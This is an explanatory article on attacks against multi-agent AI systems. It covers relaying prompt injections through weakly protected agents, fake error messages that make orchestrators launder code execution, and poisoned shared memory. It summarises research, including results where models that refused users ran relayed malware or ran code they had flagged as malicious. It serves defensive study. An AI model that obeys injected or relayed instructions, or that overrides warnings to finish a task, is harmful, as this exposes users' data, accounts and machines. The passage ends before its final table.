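# Attacks on Multi-Agent AI Systems Through Their Least-Protected Agent

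## How one agent can expose the others

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) connected to tools that let it take actions such as reading files, sending mail or running code. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared files or delegated tasks. Software companies sell such systems for customer service, programming and office administration, and each agent commonly has one narrow job. Builders often protect some agents in a system better than others. An attacker who fails to manipulate a well-protected agent can therefore try a less protected one, or use that agent to send instructions to the better-protected one. Researchers documented several such attacks in 2025 and 2026, under various names.

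*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts participants rather than models. Four agents that run on the same model make a multi-agent system if others can address each of them separately, but a planner and a checker that work as steps inside one participant do not. This distinction matters for security because agents on the same model can have different permissions and checks.

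### A broadband company with four agents

Imagine a broadband company that runs its customer support on these agents:

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat agent | Messages that customers type on the website | Answer questions, pass on requests | Newest model; guardrail on every message and reply |
| Document reader | Bills, contracts and identity papers that customers upload | Open any customer's file and add summaries to it | Older model; no guardrail |
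| Ticket sorter | Complaints sent to a public mailbox | Set a category and urgency, recommend a next step | Small, cheap model; no guardrail |
| Records agent | Tasks from inside the system, notes in customer files | Change addresses, cancel contracts, pay refunds | Newest model; no guardrail, since no customer talks to it |

A guardrail is a check that screens the input or output of a model or agent and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Privilege means what an agent or account may read, change or run; the records agent has a lot of privilege and the chat agent has almost none. The document reader and the ticket sorter are auxiliary agents, which do supporting jobs. All four agents work under an orchestrator (called a supervisor in some products), the agent or program that receives a task and assigns parts of it to other agents.

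In normal use, a customer who has moved house uploads a new tenancy agreement and asks the chat agent to update the account. The chat agent passes the request to the orchestrator, which gives the document to the document reader. The document reader reports the new address, and the orchestrator has the records agent enter it. Each point at which one agent passes a task, message or result to another is a handoff. At the last handoff, the records agent receives one line of plain English containing the address, with no indication of whether it came from the customer, the company or a stranger's PDF. Yang and colleagues describe more generally how a run becomes unsafe once a summary or a delegation drops the origin of the information, even if every exchange is valid on its own.

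### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as text in the same context, and it cannot reliably distinguish them. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

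*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the user is the attacker and types the text, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants the text in a web page, document or email that the agent later reads. In indirect injection the user is a victim, and one poisoned page can reach every user whose agent retrieves it. For the broadband company, a hostile message to the chat agent is direct injection, and a hostile sentence inside an uploaded bill is indirect.

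Better models can still be hijacked. NIST, the US standards agency, reports on a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They found at least one successful attack against each model. The result shows that none of the models was immune, but with so many attempts, it doesn't indicate how often any of them would fail in use.

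An injected request can look harmless. Model makers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and getting around that training (jailbreaking) takes extra work. But as Brodt and colleagues point out, an attacker can skip that work by injecting text that asks for something the model would normally do. The records agent's job is to pay refunds, and a request to refund the wrong person looks much like a request to refund the right one.

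The records agent would then be a confused deputy, a program with legitimate permissions that is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them. The idea is much older than language models, but an attacker can trick a language model with an ordinary sentence.

### Lateral movement

Intruders in ordinary computer networks usually break in where they can, then move from machine to machine toward the one they want. Security engineers call this lateral movement, and they call using a compromised machine as a relay pivoting. *Effective Pivot Attack Detection via System and Network Information* (2026) describes a typical sequence. The attacker gets into a first machine by tricking an employee out of a password or through an insecure web interface. They then map the network with a standard scanning program and open a connection through the machine to an internal target. Safeguards that would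 have stopped the same traffic from outside let it through because it comes from a valid internal address. The attacker can then send malicious software to the target or pull private data out, and can repeat the process from the new machine.

In *AI agents as attack pivots*, the security consultant Schneider (2026) sorts the classic lateral movement techniques into network-based movement, which exploits connections between machines, and identity-based movement, which replays stolen passwords or access tokens. He adds a third class, agent-mediated lateral movement. Here the attacker needs no new connection or stolen token, because the agent already has access to several systems, and a sentence in something the agent reads is enough to redirect that access.

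Schneider anticipates the objection that this is just identity abuse, since the agent does use credentials, and answers that the attacker never touches them. Whether to call this a new class of attack or a variant of an old one is partly a matter of labeling. But the difference matters to people monitoring the system, because they see no unusual login or connection, and the log shows the company's own agent doing things it has permission to do.

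Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and that lateral movement is the sixth of its seven stages. The stages are initial access (the injection itself), privilege escalation (jailbreaking), reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective (the theft or damage the attacker was after). Attackers may skip or merge stages.

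Lateral movement can be classified by the boundary it crosses. Within one application, an agent that has read hostile text can contaminate the orchestrator's working context, and the orchestrator then activates another agent. An application with broad permissions on a device can launch other applications there. Between devices, an email assistant can copy the hostile instructions into the messages it sends, which infects the recipients' assistants. Where applications share a database, or one model's output is the next model's input, poisoned text travels along with the normal data. One successful injection may then compromise many systems.

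The paper has less evidence for the lateral movement stage than for injection in general. Its table lists 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Eleven of these include some form of lateral movement, none of them from 2023, and only one, an October 2024 demonstration called Prompt Infection, is labeled "cross-agent". The table omits at least one relevant case, an attack on ServiceNow's business software made public in November 2025, so the count is a minimum.

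### Three ways to the broadband company's refunds

Suppose an attacker wants the company to pay them a refund from another customer's account. They ask the chat agent, but the guardrail blocks the message, even after they reword it.

An attacker can also address a weaker agent directly. Anyone may write to the complaints mailbox, and the ticket sorter reads everything sent there. The document reader may have its own network address that a developer opened for testing and forgot. Some platforms create a direct path on purpose. Amazon Bedrock, the subject of Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, has a router that can send simple requests straight to a sub-agent. Direct access lets the attacker use whatever abilities the weaker agent has. Mislabeled complaints from the ticket sorter would be a nuisance, but the document reader can open any customer's file, so misusing it would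 cause a data breach. Neither agent can pay the refund.

An attacker who wants money can use a weak agent to pass orders to a stronger one. The attacker submits a complaint with text that leads the ticket sorter to report an approved refund awaiting payment and to recommend the records agent for the job. The orchestrator follows the recommendation and sends the records agent a well-formed task from inside the system, and the records agent pays the refund. The attacker never contacts the records agent directly, and the ticket sorter never has permission to issue refunds.

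A slower method is to leave text in a shared store. The attacker uploads a bill containing a hidden instruction, and the document reader copies the instruction into its summary in the customer's file. Nothing happens until three weeks later, when the customer rings about something else. The records agent opens the file for background, and the instruction enters its context as part of the company's own notes. The two agents exchanged no message, so a check on messages between agents would have missed the attack. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence, in which the text stays inactive in a document or mailbox until a later query retrieves it. Pillar Security's *Cross-Agent / Inter-Agent Abuse*, an entry in a vendor's catalogue of risks, describes a more direct version, in which one agent writes a file and an agent with higher privilege executes it.

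Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish the transfer of messages, the spread of stored state from one run into later ones, and the transfer of authority, in which a message or note leads an agent to use a privileged tool. One attack can involve all three. To test whether a failure depends on agents working together, they propose cutting the connection between the agents and checking whether the attack still works. The direct attack on the document reader does still work, so it exploits an ordinary single-agent weakness that the system has only made reachable. The relayed refund fails once the ticket sorter can no longer influence the records agent, and the buried instruction fails if the records agent does not read the document reader's notes.

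### How protection becomes uneven

Companies usually put the guardrail on the customer chat window because they expect abuse there and because the press is most likely to notice failures there. Text from the same public also enters through email, file uploads and database notes, but it doesn't go through the same check.

Cost and speed can also leave an agent less protected. Sorting complaints is easy, high-volume work, so the company gives it to a small or old model, which may be easier to mislead. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, calls defences at every possible attack surface costly and fragile, and warns that they can slow a system badly. It favours testing the whole system and putting defences around the components that prove most vulnerable. This is sensible as long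 as the tests identify the right components and the company repeats them whenever something changes.

Companies keep adding agents to their systems. Another department may connect its scheduling agent under default settings that let it communicate with every agent already there, and nobody reruns the security review. AppOmni, a security company that examined ServiceNow's agents, identified insecure model selection and the default grouping of agents into teams as settings that can enable risky collaboration nobody intended.

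The last cause is that builders tend to trust what one of their agents reports to another as they would trust output from their own code, although the report may consist largely of text from a stranger. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) compares these systems with web browsers, which have strict rules to keep content from different sites separate. In multi-agent systems, the line between trusted and untrusted content is blurry. The agents exchange plans, action histories, progress reports and results at each step of coordination, and any of these may contain text from a hostile web page.

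### Weak protection and low privilege

An agent's protection is how hard it is to mislead, and its privilege is what it can do once misled. Badly protected agents are often unimportant, as the ticket sorter is, but some have a lot of privilege. The broadband company's best-protected agent, the chat agent, cannot change anything. Its most powerful agent, the records agent, runs on a good model but has no guardrail, on the assumption that it will only receive internal messages. The document reader cannot alter accounts, but it can read every customer's papers, a large privilege that a list of "agents that can make changes" would miss.

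The usual advice is least privilege, the rule that each agent gets only the permissions its task requires. Under this rule, the document reader could access only the file of the customer whose document it is reading, which would shrink the data breach considerably. The rule would do less to prevent the relayed refund, because the ticket sorter already had minimal permissions. Yang and colleagues argue that the damage depends on both which agents an attacker can reach and what authority the attacker can reach through them. They don't think more interaction always means less security. Splitting work among narrow agents also limits what any one of them can do alone, and the same layout can raise or lower the risk depending on the models, the roles and what the company is trying to protect.

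### What people call it

The plainest name for moving an attack from one agent to another is "agent pivoting". The attacker either addresses the second agent directly or makes the first pass orders to it. The term is not yet widely used. Schneider uses a similar one, "attack pivots", and notes that Orca Security independently arrived at "AI Lateral Movement". Ghosh and colleagues cover much of the same material under other names. The closest risks on their list are "agent compromise (one in chain)" and "agent communication poisoning", their term for injecting false information between agents.

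Other names come from particular discoveries. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) uses "MAS hijacking" (MAS is short for multi-agent system) for attacks that manipulate which agent runs next and on what. Willison (2025) credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with coining "cross-agent privilege escalation." Rehberger's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, on Embrace The Red, covers coding agents that share a computer, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Some makers had stopped their agents from editing their own security settings, but a compromised agent could still rewrite the settings file of another agent on the same computer, removing that agent's restrictions and so increasing its privileges.

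AppOmni calls its ServiceNow finding "second-order prompt injection", a term The Hacker News (2025) repeated that November. In a second-order injection, the agent that reads the hostile text gets another agent to carry out the harmful action. The term describes the relayed refund exactly but not a direct attack on the document reader, which is one reason the names are poor substitutes for one another.

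"Protocol pivoting", the newest of them, involves two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. *A2ABreak* (2026) contrasts their trust assumptions. An MCP tool is a subordinate controlled by the program that hosts it, whereas an agent reached through A2A is an independent peer whose inner workings the protocol hides by design. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) defines the attack as getting in through one protocol, exploiting the trust assumptions between protocols, and gaining capabilities that only the other protocol offers.

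At the broadband company, an outside contractor's scheduling agent might send a message over A2A that leads the records agent to use a database tool over MCP. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) uses the term and cites work by Kim and colleagues in which an outside agent got an internal MCP tool to perform sensitive operations without breaking either protocol's rules. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) cites a document on MCP security with a section of the same name, which warns that protections designed for one protocol at a time do not address movement between them.

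## Why a blocked attacker tries a different agent

As an invented example, suppose that one attempt at manipulation succeeds 2% of the time against the broadband company's chat agent, 5% against the records agent, 10% against the document reader and 30% against the ticket sorter. Suppose also that the attacker can get text to all four agents and needs only one success, and that the attempts are statistically independent. An attacker who tries each agent once will then succeed 41.3% of the time.

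The easiest way to work this out is to start from the chance of failing everywhere. The attacker fails at the four agents with probabilities 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. The product of these is 0.587, so at least one attempt works in the remaining 41.3% of cases. For any number of agents, the formula is

P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the chance that one attempt succeeds at agent i, and Π is the instruction to multiply the terms for all the agents.

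If the company cuts the chat agent's rate tenfold to 0.2%, P falls only to 40.3%. Even if nobody could mislead the chat agent, P would still be just above 40%. If the company instead cuts the ticket sorter's rate from 30% to 2%, P falls to 17.9%.

Improving the ticket sorter lowers P more, mainly because its rate has further to fall. Each percentage point off the chat agent's rate lowers P by about 0.6 points, and each point off the ticket sorter's rate lowers it by about 0.8. These effects are similar, but the company can take 28 points off the ticket sorter's rate and at most 2 off the chat agent's. The formula doesn't include the cost or difficulty of either improvement. Moving the ticket sorter to a better model may be cheap, while getting an already good agent from 2% to 0.2% is likely to be hard.

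### Repeated attempts and their cost

Attackers rarely stop after one try. If they make n attempts at each agent, the formula becomes 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and P rises quickly:

| Protection | 1 try at each agent | 5 tries at each | 20 tries at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 41.3% | 93.1% | over 99.9% |
| Chat agent cut to 0.2% | 40.3% | 92.4% | over 99.9% |
| Ticket sorter cut to 2% | 17.9% | 62.7% | 98.1% |
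| All four agents at 2% | 7.8% | 33.2% | 80.1% |

Each attempt takes time, may require a new account, and risks alerting someone. Without these drawbacks, even the last row would offer little protection against a patient attacker. With a constant success rate p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, which is 50 at the chat agent and between three and four at the ticket sorter. If c is the combined time, effort and risk of one attempt, the expected total per success is c/p. Switching to the ticket sorter is therefore worthwhile as long as c there is less than fifteen times its value at the chat agent.

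The attacker may use part of that saving to find the second agent, which can be hidden behind a supervisor on a platform such as Amazon Bedrock. If an attempt takes the same effort at both agents, the attacker can put the effort of about 46 attempts into the search and still use less effort overall than by staying with the first agent.

A limit on failed attempts gives an attacker more reason to switch agents. Suppose the company blocks a sender after ten failures. In ten attempts, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding against the chat agent and a 97% chance against the ticket sorter. If the company counts failures separately for each agent, an attacker who has used up ten attempts at the chat agent gets ten more at the complaints mailbox.

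### What the compromised agent can reach

The calculation so far overstates the attacker's chances because it assumes that compromising any agent is enough to achieve the attacker's goal. An attacker who controls the ticket sorter gains nothing valuable if the orchestrator ignores the sorter's recommendations.

A second number, rᵢ, is the chance that control of agent i leads to something valuable, either directly or through another agent. The formula then becomes P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢrᵢ). If r is 1 for the records agent, 0.5 for the document reader, 0.1 for the chat agent and 0 for the ticket sorter, then P is 9.9% with one try at each, and improving the ticket sorter does not change P. If the orchestrator instead acts on the ticket sorter's recommendations half the time, the ticket sorter's r becomes 0.5 and P rises to 23.4%.

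The company could make the ticket sorter harder to mislead. If attacks then mislead it 2% of the time, P falls to 10.8%. The company could instead leave the ticket sorter as it is and have the orchestrator check its recommendations. If that lowers r from 0.5 to 0.05, P falls to 11.3%, which is nearly the same.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, similarly argues that a hidden malicious rule in an agent without authority may do nothing, while a modestly susceptible model with too many permissions can cause substantial harm. But in his example of a company that runs the same agent on laptops, build servers and cloud accounts, agents that can only draft text can still pass a hostile instruction to agents that can delete files. To tell whether an agent's r is zero, one therefore has to know both its permissions and who reads its output.

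### Agents that fail together

The independence assumption is weakest when agents run on the same model. A text that misleads one of them has a good chance of misleading the others, and one that fails will probably fail on the rest too. Agents with identical guardrails also share any gaps in them.

If the attempts aren't independent, P may differ from 41.3%, but the four original rates still limit it. P is at least 30%, the highest single rate, and equals 30% if every attack that works on a stronger agent also works on the ticket sorter. It is at most 47%, the sum of the rates, and equals 47% if no two attempts ever succeed together. At the lower limit, improving the chat agent has no effect on P, while lowering the ticket sorter's rate to 2% reduces P to 10%, the document reader's rate. The case for improving the weakest agent therefore doesn't depend on independence.

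If a company has already cut the success rate of attacks on each of its four agents to 2%, an attacker who tries each agent once has a 7.8% chance of breaking in when the agents fail independently. That chance would fall to as little as 2% if the agents tend to fail against the same attacks. But an attack that works on one agent may then work on all four, and Matsuoka lists this correlated exposure among the reasons his scenario could be unusually damaging.

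Successive attacks on one agent aren't independent either, because attackers learn from failed attempts. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes an invented attack on an airline-booking assistant in which the attacker works out the assistant's rules partly from the wording of its refusals.

### Models that refuse a user and obey another agent

How far a weak agent reaches depends on whether a stronger agent will do what it asks. A group of researchers tested this in 2025 by trying to get language models to install malware (hostile software) that opens a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's. They gave each model a tool for running commands and an instruction to complete tasks "efficiently and securely", and delivered the request in three ways:

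- In the direct test, a user typed the request.
- In the document test, the request sat in a file from the agent's knowledge base, as tiny white text on a white background, and the agent retrieved the file while answering an ordinary question.
- In the relay test, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent that had access to the terminal.

The latest version of the paper covers 18 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus, three Gemini models, and open models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It reports that the direct request succeeded against 94.4% of the models, the document against 83.3% and the relayed request against 100%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

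An earlier version, which covered 17 models, reported much lower rates of 41.2% for direct requests, 52.9% for documents and 82.4% for relayed requests. The researchers later dropped one small Llama model and added GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this explains little of the increase. The earlier version reports a single result per model and delivery route. For the later version, the researchers tried six prompts, combining three ways of packaging the malware with two wordings. The detailed results match the headline rates if a model counts as vulnerable when at least one of the six prompts worked. Much of the jump from 41.2% to 94.4% may therefore come from giving the attacker more tries, as in the calculation above.

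Counting individual attempts gives a more useful comparison. Across all models and prompts, the malware ran in roughly 74% of direct attempts, 58% of document attempts and 81% of relayed attempts. The average advantage of going through another agent, compared with asking directly, is thus fairly small. It is much larger for models that usually refused a user, as these results show:

| Model | Direct request, successes out of 6 | Poisoned document | Relayed by an agent |
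|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Claude 4 Sonnet ran the malware in one of six direct attempts and four of six relayed ones. For Llama 3.3, relaying the request was slightly less effective than asking directly. With six attempts per cell, a difference of one means little, but the contrast in the top four rows is hard to attribute to chance. Similarly, in the earlier version, eight of the ten models that refused the direct request ran the malware when another agent passed it on.

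The researchers conclude that models apply looser rules to other agents than to people. Their results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the tests differed in more than the sender. The second agent's instructions described it as one that other agents call on to complete specific operations. The wording of the request could also change when it was relayed. Users' prompts contained pressure and odd phrasing, which may themselves trigger a refusal, but in the paper's example of a relayed attack, the second agent receives only the bare command.

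Which explanation is right matters to the company but not to the attacker. Telling the records agent to distrust other agents might help if the cause is misplaced trust, but would help less if the first agent has turned a suspicious message into an ordinary-looking task. In either case, a model's refusal of a hostile user in a test is weak evidence of how it will treat a request from another agent.

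The researchers also repeated the tests on three models with narrower tools. When the tool could only check whether a network address responded, the direct and document attacks still worked by attaching an extra command to the address. The relayed attack failed because the second agent kept only the address. With a file-search tool that has a built-in option for running commands, all three models carried out the relayed attack as well. A narrow tool helped only when it had no such option, which supports the point about reach, that a model that obeys an attacker can do only what its tools allow.

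### Whether a persistent attacker needs to switch

An attacker could also keep working on the agent that blocked them, and there is good evidence that this often succeeds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

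The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. The attacker writes candidate texts, scores the results and uses the most promising candidates to write new ones. Depending on the defence, the team ran this loop with mathematical optimisation, a model trained by trial and error, a search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, or human contestants. One defence, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of agent tasks, which the language-model search raised to 96%.

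Some combinations resisted attack better. The table shows the share of attack scenarios in which the search found a working text within 800 queries, with the median number of queries for successful searches in brackets. PIGuard is a small classifier that looks for injected instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any tool call from the first run, since that call probably came from the document.

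| Model | No added defence | PIGuard | MELON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% (13) | 71% (46) | 89% (20) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% (14) | 61% (45) | 95% (13) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% (58) | 49% (82) | 71% (110) |

PIGuard got better results, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

People did better than the search. More than 500 took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and Nasr and colleagues report that the contestants beat every challenge. But most submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, only 0.2% to 0.3% worked. At a constant 0.2%, an attacker would need about 350 independent attempts for an even chance of success, which a large group of contestants can easily make.

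These results show that a blocked attempt doesn't prove an agent is safe, but switching to another agent can still help an attacker. The team wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken at all, so it gave the attacker ample computing power. The search also received detailed feedback, including the confidence scores of the detectors it was trying to fool. Someone typing into the broadband company's chat window gets only a refusal and perhaps a blocked account, so the number of attempts matters a great deal. With no added defence, the search needed more than four times as many queries for GPT-5 Mini as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a company runs its chat agent on GPT-5 Mini and its document reader on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document reader is the easier target.

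Persistence also brought diminishing returns, with the search usually levelling off after 100 to 200 queries. Against GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 75% of scenarios, with a median of 58 queries. If every query had the same chance of success, that median would imply a chance of about 1.2% each, and the search would have succeeded in nearly every scenario long before query 800. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, and an attacker stuck on a hard one may gain more from switching targets than from another hundred attempts. Nasr and colleagues believe that running several searches in parallel would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, so the plateau may partly reflect their method.

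The researchers left out one family of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan of action before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the scenarios they chose, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. They note that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks. But where a company uses one, repeated attacks on that agent are unlikely to succeed, so an attacker has a strong reason to look for another.

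These single-agent tests also don't address privilege. Someone who spends a week getting past the chat agent's guardrail no longer needs to find a less protected agent, but must still influence the records agent to obtain a refund. An attacker can avoid that step only by starting with an agent that has the necessary privileges.

### Evidence from real attacks

Whether attackers actually switch agents after a refusal is harder to establish. In a sponsored article in SC Media, an author from the security company Sophos writes that the best-known cases of indirect prompt injection are still research demonstrations. The article also cites an April 2026 Google study of a large public archive of web pages. The study found injections ranging from pranks to attempted data theft, and a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026, so people are trying prompt injection outside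 laboratories. But these injections are planted for whichever agent happens to read the page, and counting them cannot show whether an attacker had first failed against a different agent.

Matsuoka searched research and incident reports up to 5 August 2026 for a more elaborate scenario, in which a dormant instruction spreads to many agents and a later message activates it. He found separate real incidents that resemble parts of this scenario, but no public case of the full sequence. His review is only weak evidence about how often blocked attackers change targets, because he was not looking for that behavior.

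Neither source documents a real-world attack in which a blocked attacker switched agents. The evidence for switching comes from calculation and researchers' experiments. A real case could be easy to miss. The chat agent's guardrail would record a blocked message, the complaints mailbox would receive an odd email an hour later, and nobody would connect the two unless the company compared the logs.

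## Experiments in which a web-reading agent triggered a code-running agent

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov published the best-known experiments on this kind of relay in March 2025, in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. The attacker controls only a piece of content, such as a web page. The user has no bad intentions and asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of the page. The attack succeeds if the system runs the attacker's program, which can then take over the user's computer or steal data from the closed-off environment where the agents work.

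The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen (from Microsoft), CrewAI and MetaGPT. A framework is ready-made software for connecting agents that usually supplies the orchestrator. AutoGen offers a choice of orchestrators, including Magentic-One, which writes a plan, hands out the steps and revises the plan when a step fails. The agents ran on 2024 models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o. The hostile content was a web page, a page that redirected to another, a file on the user's computer, an image or an audio recording. The researchers ran each variant ten times.

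With GPT-4o, the web-based attacks got the system to run the malicious code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. In some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack worked every time. Ten trials leave a wide margin of error, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten about 6% of the time. The ranking of the orchestrators is therefore less certain than the main finding that the attack worked often and across several designs.

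### How one run unfolds

A typical run has six steps:

1. The user asks the orchestrator to summarize a web page.
2. The orchestrator gives the job to the web agent, which can open pages but cannot run code.
3. The page imitates an error message. It claims that its contents will only become readable after a certain program has run, and it supplies the program.
4. The web agent reports the error and the suggested remedy to the orchestrator.
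5. The orchestrator treats the error as an obstacle to the user's request and changes its plan. It asks the code agent to run the program.
6. The code agent receives a task from the orchestrator, as it always does, and runs it.

The web agent has followed its instructions by accurately reporting what the page says. The orchestrator has also done its job, which includes finding ways around errors. Multi-agent systems are useful partly because they can recover from a broken link or missing software without involving the user, and the attack depends on that ability.

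Triedman and colleagues call this laundering the attacker's request. The web agent, a trusted part of the system, reads the request on a web page and passes it on as a status report. The orchestrator then turns the report into an instruction for the code agent. By the time the code agent receives it, the message may contain no sign that the request came from a web page.

The user may not notice anything either. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) ran the malware tests described in the previous section. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, they report that every model they tested still answered the user's question correctly in the relayed attack while the malware ran in the background.

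### Why it differs from ordinary prompt injection

A fake error message makes the harmful action look like a step toward what the user wanted, whereas an ordinary indirect injection is an instruction to abandon the user's task. The agent that has to carry out the action never saw the page containing the fake error.

Ordinary injections, the baseline, almost never led to the code running. The hijacking attacks succeeded even when the individual agents resisted both direct and indirect injection. A company could therefore test each agent with standard injection texts, find no failures, and still have a system that an attacker can hijack.

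The gap between the two methods is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed that fixed injection texts can understate the risk. Ordinary injection with optimised texts also had much higher success rates in the browser tests of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), where indirect attacks succeeded 62.2% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 42.9% against GPT-5.4, although they never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. These tests had different goals from the 2025 experiments, so the rates are not directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that the near-zero baseline was due only to the strength of the models.

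### Warnings that stopped nothing

In some of the runs Triedman and colleagues published, an agent called the content suspicious, but the system ran the code anyway. One of these runs began with a file containing an ordinary injection, so the problem isn't limited to fake errors.

An agent's warning is text in a message, and the orchestrator reads it along with the rest of the message. Unless the program that connects the agents has a rule to halt on a warning, the next step is up to the orchestrator's model, which is trying to complete the user's request. Similarly, if the web agent refuses, the orchestrator may record a failed step and look for another agent that can complete it.

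A single model can also recognize an attack and still carry it out. When Lupinacci and colleagues sent their malware request directly, 17 models ran it, including five that had identified it as malicious. The researchers attribute this to the request's urgent wording and the models' access to a tool that could fulfil it. They call this flaw "capability implies permission".

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) provides similar evidence from newer models. It tested an attack that steals the data identifying a logged-in user to a website. In 72 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model warned the user about the attack 94% of the time, and the data reached the attacker 32% of the time. Only 4 runs had no warning, so at least 19 of the 23 successful thefts came with one. The researchers looked for warnings in the system's final answer, which the user reads after the agents have finished.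 A warning at that point is too late to prevent the theft, but it is still useful because the user can log out or change a password.

### Three demonstrations of the design choices behind it

The security company Trail of Bits rebuilt the attack as a set of small demonstrations called pajaMAS, using Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents. They come without success rates, so they show that the attack routes exist but not how often they work. They are useful because each one isolates a decision that a developer might easily make.

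The *simple_mas* demonstration has an orchestrator, a web agent and a code agent, like the systems in the 2025 paper. When a user asks for a summary of a hostile page, the web agent passes the code on the page to the code agent, which runs it. In this version, the web agent itself delegates the task. The design permits the attack by letting an agent that reads strangers' text give work to an agent that runs programs, which accepts the work without checking its origin. Trail of Bits suggests attaching a record of the source to each input, adding to that record at each handoff, and using ordinary program code to block forbidden sequences. The group behind the 2025 paper later proposed its own defence.

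In *agent_memory_mas*, the web agent can save the user's preferences for later. The user has it open a page containing a false preference that the agent should send any code it finds on a website to the code agent without asking, and the agent saves this. When the user later asks about a different page that contains code, the web agent sends the code to the code agent, which runs it. The second page needs no instructions to an agent, so scanning that page for them would not catch the attack. The developer's mistake was to let the agent store free text from the web as though the user had written it. A weather assistant that only needs to remember a temperature unit could accept only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius", so a page could at worst change the unit.

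The third demonstration, *defense_mas*, adds a security check: the web agent can have a language model examine web content before using it. The attacker gets around this by putting the instruction in the page's address, after the # sign, where the name of a section normally goes. The user copies and pastes the address, perhaps without reading to the end, so the instruction arrives as part of the user's own request. The check doesn't cover that request because the developer assumed hostile text could only come from the web.

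In all three demonstrations, text from outside the system could influence which agent acted next. A better model might refuse the particular texts that Trail of Bits used, but other texts could still enter by the same routes.

### Results on newer models

The models in the 2025 paper are now old, and nobody appears to have published an exact replication on 2026 models. Lupinacci and colleagues extended the evidence to mid-2025 models, but they used a simpler system with two agents.

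The closest experiments with newer models are Malla and Siby's, published in August 2026, which cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They don't involve running malicious code, but they address whether dividing the work among agents makes an attack more likely to succeed than giving one agent all the tools, a question the 2025 paper leaves open.

The researchers built two versions of a web assistant in CrewAI, one of the frameworks from the 2025 experiments. The first gave every tool to a single agent, while the second used a dispatcher to send tasks to specialist agents for shopping, social media, forms, research and files, which could delegate to one another. A separate agent in the second version managed passwords. Both versions used the same model, browser and tools. As in the 2025 experiments, the attacker controlled only web content.

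One of the attacks closely resembles the fake error message. The user asks the assistant to buy a product and, if anything goes wrong, to look for known fixes online and apply them. The shop reports an error at checkout. In a planted forum post, the attacker claims that the fix is to save the user's session data to a file and upload it to a checking service, which the attacker runs. Websites use session data to recognize a logged-in user, so a thief can use the data to act as that user. In the multi-agent version, the shopping agent asks the research agent for help, the research agent finds the post, and the file agent saves and uploads the data. The file agent handled the sensitive data itself a moment earlier, but it no longer has that context when it receives the order to upload, so the order looks like a routine repair.

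In another attack, an email leads the assistant to a shop with a fake Amazon login page. The shopping agent asks the password agent for the Amazon login, and the password agent enters it without checking the site's address.

The table shows how often each attack fully succeeded, with 36 runs behind each figure:

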